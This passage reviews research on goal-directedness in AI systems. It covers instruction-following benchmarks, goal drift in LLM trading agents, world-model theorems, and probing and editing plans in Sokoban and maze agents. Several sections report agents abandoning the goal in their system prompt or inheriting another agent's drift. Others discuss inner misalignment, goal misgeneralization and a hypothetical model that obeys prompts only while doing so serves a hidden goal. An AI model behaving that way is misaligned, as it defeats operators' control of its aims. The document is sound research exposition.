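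A requested length is more like the horizon in upside-down reinforcement learning than like a return, since it specifies how long to work and not how well. Accuracy still rose with length, roughly in proportion to its logarithm. The model also changed how it worked. Words associated with checking and correcting were about twice as frequent in outputs of 4,096 tokens as in outputs of 512.

In an earlier method, S1, a program controls the length by cutting the reasoning off when the budget runs out or inserting "Wait" to prolong it. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, Aggarwal and Welleck's model scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than S1, partly because it could fit its reasoning to the budget, while S1 often stopped in the middle. They also trained a version that treats N as an upper limit. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using the rewards from both versions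 to train another reasoning model, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### Where the comparison strains

The maze agent receives its goal and its position as separate inputs, but a language model receives its instruction in the same stream of tokens as quoted emails, search results and its own earlier answers. The instruction's position in that stream affects how well the model follows it. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment in which requirements about the form of the answers accumulated over dialogues of up to 20 turns. Repeating them all at the end of the input raised the share that models fulfilled by 22 percentage points.

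In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the goal and the history conflict. A model managed a simulated share portfolio for 15 steps under a *system prompt*, the operator's standing instruction, that set profit as the goal. The researchers then edited this prompt to ask for low emissions and left the history unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, and so failed a test almost identical to the first of the five checks. The version of Sonnet that reasons before acting did well.

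Another difference is that a prompt doesn't come with a test of success. A program can check whether an agent is at e1, but whether a letter is persuasive depends on who reads it. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, and this choice can greatly change the measured success rate. In a case that Kutomanov cites, models received ten instructions at once. Their success rate was 66% according to a judge model, but 21% according to a program that checked the same kind of requirement.

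The training also differs, since a goal-conditioned policy learns from episodes with goals attached, while a language model learns mostly by predicting text that people wrote for their own purposes. Later training on instructions makes the prompt work more like a goal, but it also teaches habits that can override a prompt. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests this with 1,012 questions whose instructions go against common training practice, for example by asking for code without comments or for deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the English questions, with 76 out of 100. On requests for wrong answers, o3-mini scored 94, GPT-4.1 scored 31 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.

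A zero here may reflect a trained reluctance to state falsehoods, which many operators would want. Reasoning before answering usually helped. It raised Qwen3-235B's overall score from 40 to 54, but on question correction, one of the question types, the reasoning version scored 6 and the ordinary version 35.

Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *Harness-IF* (2026) compares 12 models on coding tasks with many rules. All 12 did worse on rules that opposed the models' usual behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79% on these rules and 86% overall, while GPT-5.5 scored 77% and 83%.

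### How fully models pursue the goal in the prompt

A model that misses its goal may lack the ability to reach it or may not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining *goal-directedness* as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

R is the model's average return, R₀ is the return from random choices, and R* is the return the model would get if it fully used its abilities. The estimate of R* comes from testing each skill separately and simulating a model that applies all of them.

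One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it any number of times, with a random error each time. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Goal-directedness is the model's gain over that average divided by the gain its measuring skill allows. If a model could average 17 cm but averages 16.5 cm, it scores 1.5/2 = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring skill allows.

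Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, did not reach 1 on all tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but built a poor pair of towers after one measurement. The length of the text did not explain the decline. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but its performance stayed far below R*.

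Everitt and colleagues point out that a model may be balancing the task against aims from its training, such as keeping answers short. A low score therefore means only that the model doesn't fully pursue the task, not that it has no aims. They used only one environment and left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, in mazes written out as text. It chose the best move 97% of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 79% on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference. But when a maze contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them,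 the model took the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal 71% of the time in this maze, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress because it learned about games from its training text.

Prompts can also contain more goals than a model can meet. According to Kutomanov, the best of 20 models in a 2025 test included only 68% of 500 required words in a report. In another test, hardly any answers followed all 80 rules. Such a low rate can occur without a sudden breakdown, because a model that follows each rule independently 95% of the time follows all 80 in only 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 1.7% of answers.

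Kutomanov's own experiment measures this limit with the simplest possible rules, each of which replaces one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 rules before its accuracy fell below 95%, or about 18 when every word needed replacing. *SEQUOR* (2026) shows that models also follow even a single constraint less reliably as a conversation goes on. Kutomanov puts the decline over 50 turns at more than 11% for one constraint and more than 38% for several.

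Newer models are less likely to drift from their goal under pressure from their surroundings. *Technical Report* (2025), which introduced the share-trading test, reports that all its agents drifted when news and messages argued against their goal, though they drifted less when the prompt insisted that the assigned goal was their only one. In Menon and colleagues' version of the test, newer models hardly drifted over 30 steps. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the prompt. Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it.

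Giving the system prompt too little priority over other text explains only part of this drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, the two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it was among the models that drifted most easily. An operator therefore has to test resistance to a contradictory message separately from resistance to a misleading history.

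### A critic for possible outcomes

In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) connect a prompted language model to a goal-conditioned value function. They leave GPT-4's weights unchanged and train a separate critic with two hidden layers. The critic estimates Q(s,a,g), the likelihood of reaching outcome g if the model adopts strategy a in situation s. The strategy is a short statement such as "appeal to the charity's credibility". They train the critic on recorded episodes from weaker agents, using random later states as goals and the same expectile regression as GCIVL. A language model summarises each situation and turns the summary into a vector, so the critic processes no text.

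At run time, the system works as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes a strategy.
2. A language model writes two good outcomes and two bad ones that might follow.
3. The critic estimates how likely each outcome is.
4. GPT-4 reads the estimates, may revise its strategy once, and then acts.

In one conversation, GPT-4 planned to tell a sceptical donor about a charity's achievements. The critic estimated an 11% chance that the donor would become interested and a 58% chance that they would remain unconvinced. GPT-4 then planned to address the scepticism with financial reports.

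The researchers tested the system on online shopping, the deduction game Avalon, and persuading a donor, played by GPT-3.5, to give up to $2.

| Method | Shopping success | Avalon wins | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with reasoning only | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
| Best method with search | 48% | 42% | $0.78 |
| Critic with goals | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |
| Critic that predicts only success | 27% | 25% | $0.53 |
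| Choosing among five strategies instead of revising one | 30% | 28% | $0.61 |

With 100 runs per task, the five-point lead in Avalon could easily be chance. The time savings are clearer, since a shopping decision took 5 seconds, compared with 46 for the best search method. Most of the benefit over plain GPT-4 disappears if the critic predicts only overall success, so the benefit seems to depend on giving GPT-4 information about what might go wrong.

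Whether this avoids search depends on the definition. The system scores one strategy without comparing it to another, so it doesn't clearly pass the fourth check. But it proposes a strategy, evaluates it and can reject it, which Sourbut counted as deliberation. A new prompt can change the outcomes that the language model writes, but the critic's estimates still come from one task's data. Hong and colleagues say their main limitation is having to train a critic for every task.

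### Ruthenis and Shah on reasoning models

Reasoning models revived the argument over search because they visibly do more work after receiving a problem. Thane Ruthenis and Rohin Shah, who both write about AI safety, discussed this online after OpenAI introduced its o-series of reasoning models. Shah, a co-author of Everitt's study, had earlier argued that trained networks probably wouldn't contain a search, because heuristics need less computation and training strongly favours efficiency.

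Ruthenis found this ironic in retrospect, since developers were now eager to spend huge sums on computation at run time. On Ruthenis's account, a reasoning model essentially generates candidates and rejects the bad ones. The part that rejects candidates is easy to replace, because it is either the model's evaluation of candidates against the prompt or an outside program such as a theorem-prover. If so, one could retarget a very capable search by changing one compact element, either the prompt or the evaluator. Ruthenis added that the argument from efficiency doesn't apply to the kind of search Wentworth had described, which uses a problem's constraints to narrow it down, but expected many learned algorithms to be messier than that.

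Shah agreed that changing the prompt or the evaluator would retarget such systems, and said this was already true of any chatbot. But Shah doubted that the first transformative AI systems would have an "explicitly represented goal such that you can retarget the search". Better results from longer thinking are not evidence of such a goal.

The distinction matters for the proposal to correct a network by finding and rewriting its internal goal. That proposal is meant for a model with the wrong goal, perhaps one that obeys prompts only while doing so serves that goal. If prompts kept working all the way to superintelligence, Shah would conclude that alignment had not been a problem, and nobody would need the proposal.

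The first three checks concern the claim that both accept. Current models broadly pass the first, since a new prompt usually changes what they do, although two models in the share-trading test missed the change. Results on the second are mixed, because models often pursue a goal without using their full ability or drop some of its conditions. On the third, prompted models do far better than any other policy described so far. They accept requests that nobody has written before, but their scores drop when a request conflicts with their usual behavior.

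The fourth check favours Ruthenis when an outside program compares the candidates, because the comparison is visible in the code. The check is harder to apply to a single chain of reasoning. If the text lists two plans and rejects one, the model appears to have compared them at run time. But the model may not act on what it writes, as when Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't use its own advice. Arghal and colleagues looked for plans in GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. A second network could predict the next move 66% of the time from the activity just after the reasoning. The same kind of network could predict the first five moves 7% of the time from the activity before the reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore holds some information about later moves, but this doesn't show that it compared one plan with another.

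The two claims differ on the fifth check. An outside evaluator holds the target in one place, but it can only select from what the model produces. An evaluator that accepted only wrong answers would have nothing to choose from if the model never wrote any. A prompt is also a single place that an operator can edit, but the pull of the useless key shows that the weights also influence the choice.

Shah's doubt is about a goal inside the network, and Arghal and colleagues provide some early evidence on this. They replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze with the goal or the agent in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in all layers at once, either at the tokens that describe the maze or at the token just before the move. Replacing the activity for the maze description in every layer is close to editing the prompt. Changing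 a single layer had no effect, as one would expect if the model has no compact goal to rewrite. But they tried this only at a few formatting tokens, so they may have missed a goal stored elsewhere.

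## What a policy that reaches many goals must know about its world

A policy's behaviour can show what the policy has learned about its environment, though not whether it searches. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, an observer can work out from its actions how its environment behaves. A planner needs exactly this kind of knowledge, but an agent that has it doesn't necessarily plan.

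### The agent and the error bound

The theorem is about the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. Richens and colleagues use "world model" narrowly, to mean a list of these probabilities for every s, a and s′. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people also use the term for video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model.

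Their goals are sequences of stages written in temporal logic, such as "get to c1, then be at d1 one step later". The number of stages is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also join several sequences with "or", in which case the agent has to complete only one of them. The agent is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy that satisfies

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

for every goal of depth up to n. If δ = 0.1 and the best possible policy would succeed in 60% of attempts, this agent has to succeed in at least 54%.

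The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent must see the whole state. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the probabilities must never change. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or the structure of its network. For n greater than 1, the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

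For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 at n = 51 and 0.053 at n = 201. Greater depth can offset a low success rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as an optimal agent, but its error is still at most 0.105 if it maintains that rate up to a depth of 451.

The bound is weak for rare events. For P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 201, it is 0.0105, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the condition without learning whether a one-in-a-hundred accident can happen.

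### Reading a probability from the first step

Suppose part of the maze floor is slippery, so that a step east from b1 reaches c1 only 70% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent at b1. An observer who doesn't know this figure puts the agent at a1 and gives it an either-or goal:

- start with a step east, then try the slippery step ten times and reach c1 at most k times, or
- start with a step north, then try the slippery step ten times and reach c1 more than k times.

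The agent has unlimited time to return to b1 between tries, so its chance of success depends only on the slippery step and on which branch it chooses. Its first move shows which branch it has chosen.

| k | Chance of at most k arrivals | Chance of more than k | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | North |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | North |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | East |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | East |

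The observer raises k from 0 until the agent switches from north to east. Here the best agent switches at k = 7, and dividing 7 by the number of tries gives 0.7. The published algorithm first subtracts one half from k, which gives 0.65.

An agent with δ = 0.1 must make the same choices as the best agent in all four rows. An agent with δ = 0.4 may still go north at k = 7, because 38% is slightly more than 0.6 × 62%. If it does, it will switch at k = 8, and the estimate will be 0.8. More tries reduce this uncertainty. A goal with ten tries has a depth of 21, one stage for the first step and two for each try, so the depths of 51 and 201 correspond to 25 and 100 tries.

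A program can recover the whole model by repeating the procedure for all 1,600 combinations of cell, move and possible next cell in the maze. It needs only the agent's choices, so it works even if the weights are secret. In the original maze, where each move from a given cell always has the same result, one try per combination is enough because the agent has to choose whichever branch is possible.

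### Agents with simpler goals

A second theorem covers agents that are perfect at goals for the very next step but may fail at all others. Richens and colleagues prove that we may learn nothing about the size of P from such an agent's choices. If an agent at b1 goes east when it has to be at c1 one step later, we can infer that no other move is more likely to get there, but not whether the move succeeds 90% of the time or 1% of the time. The proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effect, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

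Most of the goal-conditioned policies in earlier sections fall between the two theorems. They accept a single destination to reach eventually, so the goal has depth one but need not be reached at the next step.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much a policy reveals if it is optimal for just one reward function. If all possible environments are equally likely beforehand, a deterministic policy of this kind provides exactly

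(number of states) × log₂(number of actions)

bits of information about the environment. With twenty cells and four moves, this is 40 bits, or two bits per cell to pick out the right move. An exact list of probabilities would take infinitely many bits, so such a policy determines only a small part of a model.

Harwood and colleagues also object that the goals in the earlier theorem feel unnatural. This seems fair, since few operators would ask a robot to get through a doorway at most six times out of ten. Richens and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. Their proof uses only a small set of these goals, and they expect other sets of simple tasks would work too, though they haven't yet identified more natural ones.

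### Experiments with agents that break the rules

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained each agent on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, using ten agents for each amount. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
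|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

All these agents violated the theorem's main condition. At every depth, they failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the bound guaranteed nothing. The extraction still worked because the agents did well on average. As they learned to handle deeper goals, the average error fell at about the rate the theorem predicts for agents that meet the condition.

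However, these agents were built around a world model. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to choose its actions. The extraction program had no access to this model, so the results show that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour. They do not show that a network trained without an explicit model would have one to recover.

The remaining error probably comes mostly from the agents' own models. With 100 combinations of state and action, 10,000 random steps give about a hundred tries of each. After a hundred tries, an estimate of a 20% chance is typically off by about 0.03, which is close to the lowest errors in the table. Errors in the agents' models would also explain why deeper goals barely helped with 500 steps.

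### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem requires a deterministic agent that observes the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements. If the agent may choose at random, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two branches would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. The bound is also looser for such agents. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.19 for 25 tries and 0.08 for 100, compared with 0.105 and 0.053 for deterministic agents.

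In the extension to hidden states, even an agent that receives the same observation in every state must reveal the transition probabilities if it meets the condition. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. Only the first decision takes any knowledge. After that, the agent can move at random, because it will eventually return to the right state and try the right action. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that always observed the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result, since random movement would no longer be good enough.

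Cifuentes also simplifies the goals, so that each joins only two sequences instead of a separate sequence for every possible order of successes and failures. In the slippery maze, one could ask the agent to choose between succeeding r times in a row and failing once. The best agent prefers three successes, because 0.7³ = 0.34 is more than 0.3, but not four, because 0.7⁴ = 0.24 is less. These two choices place P between 0.68 and 0.72.

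Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst case with an average, which fits the agents in the experiments better. An agent may fail badly at some test goals as long as its average shortfall from the best possible performance is small. However, the error bound then includes a term that is at least as large as this average shortfall and does not shrink as the goals get deeper.

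For hidden states, Nayebi uses bets on future observations. Suppose a light has a 60% chance of turning green in one environment and a 90% chance in another. A good agent bets on green in both, so a simple bet can't distinguish them. If the agent can instead choose a lottery with a 70% chance of winning, it should take the lottery in the first environment and bet on green in the second. Varying the lottery's odds reveals the probability, as varying k does in the maze.

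Nayebi also proves that an agent must remember some differences between histories to perform well. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent that remembers both identically must do badly after at least one of them. This applies only to distinctions that the bets test, so success cannot show that an agent keeps track of something its goals never depend on.

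### From a model to a search

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves a model is encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". "Encoded" means that someone can calculate the probabilities from the policy's answers, whether or not the network calculates its answers from the probabilities.

A designer could use lookup tables alone to build an agent that handles all the either-or goals with 100 tries in the slippery maze. There are 1,600 combinations of cell, move and next cell, each with 101 values of k, so 161,600 lines are enough to store the right first step for every case. The old 380-line table can then bring the agent back to the cell where it has to make its next try. The agent doesn't need to count its successes, since it can't influence them. An observer could recover every probability from this agent to within 0.05, although the agent only looks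 up stored answers and never compares plans.

A table that covered every goal the theorem allows would be enormous. The maze has 80 combinations of cell and move, and each stage of a goal can accept any set of them, so there are more than 10⁴⁸ goals with just two stages, before joining any with "or". The theorem sets no limit on memory, so such a table would satisfy it as well as a planner would. But real networks have limited memory, as the LessWrong post *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* points out. An agent that succeeds at a huge variety of long goals, most of which it never trained on, must therefore store something more compact than a list of answers. According to the theorem, whatever it stores must be enough to determine the transition probabilities, at least approximately.

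Even a compact policy doesn't have to search. The 101 lines for the slippery step reduce to one rule: start north if k is less than 100 × P, and east otherwise. With 100 replaced by the number of tries, the rule gives good answers for any number of tries, including ones the agent never trained on. The rule stores P explicitly, so it contains part of a world model, but it computes the answer directly, as the least-squares formula does, without working out what would happen on either branch.

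Other goals make more use of a model. To get from a1 to e5 quickly, an agent has to choose a route, and it can't read the best one directly from a list of transition probabilities. Under the theorem, the network could compute the best route when it receives the goal, or training could have stored the results in advance, as in a planning-invariant policy.

The theorem also applies only to environments that never change, so it doesn't cover the blocked doorway case that distinguished the table from the route-finding program. Once the doorway is shut, a policy with stored routes no longer meets the theorem's condition, so its failure doesn't contradict the theorem.

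Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. This is right about what an agent has to learn, but it doesn't rule out any training method. Temporal-difference learning or imitation could produce a policy that determines a world model, even if no one trained the model separately. But the theorem does imply that if an environment's probabilities are impossible to learn, no method can produce an agent that reliably achieves long goals there.

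A designer could use the extraction in two ways. The first is to give the recovered model to a planning program, which would add a search outside the network even if there is none inside. In an environment with camera images, recovering the model would take too many questions, and Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work. The second is to find errors, since the procedure recovers a wrong model if the agent acts consistently on one. Richens and colleagues suggest trying this on policies that read temporal logic, such as LTL2Action and DeepLTL. For example, if a maze agent kept walking into the blocked doorway, its choices on either-or goals about the step from b1 to c1 could show whether it still acts on a model in which the doorway is open. If those choices fit a closed doorway, the fault would more likely be in how the agent chooses its route.

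## Looking inside the network for a search and its goal

The fourth check is whether a system compares plans at run time, and the fifth is whether the goal enters that comparison at one place. Both are easy to determine for a program with readable code. For a trained network, someone has to find the plans and the goal in its internal activity. In 2022, Wentworth proposed that engineers who could do this should correct a network's goal directly.

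### Wentworth's proposal

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* describes the proposal in three steps:

1. Find the network's internal concept of what it ought to aim at, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the network's internal search.
3. Make the concept the target of the search, by rewiring the network or overwriting the search's input.

In the route-finding program from the maze, the third step would overwrite the variable that holds e1. Wentworth calls this strategy "Just Retarget the Search". *Inner alignment* is the problem that a network's own objective may differ from the one used in training. The strategy would remove this problem because engineers would set the network's objective themselves, but they would still have to choose a good one.

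The proposal assumes that the network has a suitable concept and that training produces a general-purpose search. Wentworth bases the first assumption on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that different minds in the same environment develop much the same concepts. Even if both assumptions hold, he expected complications. Engineers might have to write the target in the network's own terms instead of finding it ready-made, and to repeat the procedure during training while the search is still forming. He also thought the strategy too fragile for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. If training produces no such search, he suggested, the system may not be very dangerous.

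### Would the search have a replaceable goal?

In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah doubted the second assumption. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't go through 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then its success would depend mostly on generating good candidates, and a new target doesn't necessarily change which candidates it generates. Even a network that ran A* would need new distance estimates as well as a new end point. The program in the fifth check had this problem because its stored estimates still led towards e1.

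Wentworth replied that a search can produce its own estimates for each new goal, as A* does in the maze. *Searching for Search* (2022) adds that people often search over constraints instead of complete plans, and that many constraints stay the same when the goal changes. Someone planning a long trip will probably have to book a flight and get to the airport, whatever the destination.

Shah then asked what engineers should replace in a system that keeps giving its search new subproblems. To get from a1 to e5, for example, the search might first look for a route to c1 and then one from c1 to e3. Wentworth answered that they should replace only the target of the outermost call, e5 in this example. Shah accepted that a network could be built this way, but still expected real networks to be tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a minor role.

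Another commenter pointed to Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with rules of thumb for recognising winning positions. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but those rules and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth replied that such specialised AI systems wouldn't be the general ones that pose most of the risk. But the commenter's point applies to general systems to some extent, because they too can be much better at some goals than at others. Retargeting might therefore work but leave a much weaker system. How much weaker depends on how many of the network's shortcuts concern its environment rather than its old goal, which only experiments can determine.

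*Searching for Search* also gives a reason to doubt that transformers contain much search. Information passes through their layers only once for each prediction, which limits the number of steps. A transformer that needs the same evaluation five times in a row has to learn five copies of it. A recurrent network avoids this problem by running the same layers repeatedly, and the clearest evidence of learned planning comes from a recurrent network.

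### Decoding a plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them. Their procedure has a step for each condition:

1. Train *linear probes* to predict the agent's later behaviour from its present internal activity.
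2. Watch whether the decoded plan develops before the agent acts, and whether the agent drops bad plans.
3. Edit the activity so that it represents another plan, and see whether the agent carries that plan out.

A linear probe is a very simple classifier. If h is a list of activations, the probe's score for option k is

l_k = w_k · h,

where training sets the weights w_k. The researchers train a second probe on the raw input for comparison, because a successful probe doesn't show that the agent has worked anything out. Suppose every recorded walk from a1 goes to e1. A probe could then predict the destination from the agent's position alone. Only an advantage over the comparison probe suggests that the network has added something.

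The third step is necessary because a probe may detect something that accompanies the plan rather than the plan itself. *Searching for Search* mentions probes that seemed to find "king safety" inside AlphaZero but might have been responding to the number of pieces on the board. To test whether the network uses the information, Bush and colleagues add the probe's weights for option k to the activations, h ← h + w_k, which raises the probe's score for that option. They follow the agent to the end of the episode, because a change in its next move alone wouldn't show that its plan had changed.

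### A Sokoban agent that plans

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent in these studies is a recurrent network with three layers, which it runs three times before each move. Its designers gave it no planner or world model.

Bush and colleagues' probes predicted, for every square, whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it, and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Each probe used only the 32 activations that one layer holds for the square, and did far better than probes on the raw input. The decoded directions formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one.

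The agent also benefits from extra computing time, as one would expect of a direct optimiser. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that six extra rounds of computation before the first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. The agent had learned to walk in circles at the start of a level, and its plan improved faster than usual while it did so. On hard levels, their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

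To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the agent in 200 levels and for a box in the other 200. The researchers then edited the network's activity to favour the long route. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these edits, and how often it did so after edits based on untrained probes.

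| Layer edited | Agent's own path | Untrained probe | Path of a box | Untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

These were simple levels made for the purpose. On standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues used a more careful edit, the smallest change that raises a probe's score to a chosen level α. If p is the probe's weights for the desired direction,

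h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖².

With this edit, the box went in the chosen direction in 49% of cases. The figure was 83% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously ruining the level. Probes for the next target the agent would fill had much less effect, 5% and 13% by the same two measures. When the researchers made edits that favoured a bad plan and then stopped, the agent usually made a better plan and followed it.

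In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search, because they found no sign that it held several plans at once or attached a value to each. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reads the plan directly from the network's activations and examines the weights that build it. The network has 96 *channels*, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. A high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Fifty-nine of the channels hold the plan. Erasing what these had stored from earlier steps reduced the success rate by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37.

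They describe how a plan develops:

- Some weights start short pieces of route at the boxes and targets.
- Others extend each piece by a square at a time, and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
- Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it, so that another can replace it.
- Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

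In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first and one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the weights behind this competition, both routes remained. The agent therefore compares candidate plans at run time and passes the fourth check, at least for partial plans. But it doesn't score them by the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step. The activations don't measure a route's length. The agent prefers short routes because they usually connect a box to a target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

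Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer. That is reasonable if the strength of the routes counts as an objective. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and much of this agent's preference lies in how the routes grow.

The fifth check is harder to pass. The agent receives the targets' positions as part of its input, so an operator can redirect it to new squares by moving the targets. In that narrow sense it is a goal-conditioned policy. But the aim of putting boxes on targets is built into the weights that start and extend the routes, and none of these studies found a variable that an engineer could change to make the agent gather the boxes in a corner instead. The successful edits changed only how the agent reached the goal. Bush (2025), in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, considers retargeting infeasible in this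 environment, presumably because every level has the same aim.

### Changing the goal without finding a search

A maze-solving agent that Mini and colleagues studied in 2023 shows the opposite combination. About halfway through its network, they found a channel in which a high activation marks a place in the maze. When they set one activation to +5.5, the agent often walked to the corresponding place, although some places were harder to steer it towards. According to Bush, the agent sometimes pursued the wrong goal because its network had learned to represent a feature that was imperfectly correlated with the real one. Engineers can change this agent's destination at one place inside the network, but an agent that heads for whatever is marked, without comparing routes, could respond the same way.

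Bush then looked for both a goal and a search in an agent that plays Craftax, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Craftax seemed suitable because it has many tasks, some of which depend on others. For example, an agent needs wood to make a crafting table, and the table to make a pickaxe. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps. Bush used probes to try to predict the next achievement it would complete, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with.

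The probes were accurate, but comparison probes on the raw input were too, since the surroundings and inventory often make the next step obvious. Adding the probes' weights to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals. These results are evidence against a goal that a linear probe can detect, but the network might hold the same information in another form, as *Searching for Search* warns about such experiments.

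Changing the weights worked better. Bush further trained copies of the agent on twelve rewards, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water, with a penalty on large changes to the weights. Bush then moved only the most-changed weights from each copy into the original agent. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to earn as much of the new reward as the copy did. When Bush moved the weights for two goals at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

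Each of these sets of weights works for only one goal, though they may look like a replaceable goal. Bush reads them as strengthening existing reflexes, such as mining coal on sight, and found no sign of long-range reasoning that could serve any goal. The experiment also required training on each new goal before any weights could be moved. It usefully shows that the result of such training can fit into a small part of the network, but an operator couldn't use it to send the agent to a new goal without training on it first.

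### What a trained-in goal attaches to

If an agent has its goal in its weights, its designer needs to know what that goal is. Training may not settle which goal the agent learns, because several goals can earn the same reward. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues an unintended goal. *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (2022) distinguishes this from a capability failure and describes it as potentially more dangerous, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad states.

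*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested which features of a goal an agent learns to pursue. Brown and Young trained 108 agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained 96 of them on a second object. Afterwards they put the agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

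Nothing in training determined these choices, but they were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and predicted its choices by

P(A before B) = σ(score of A − score of B),

where σ is again the function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the rest.

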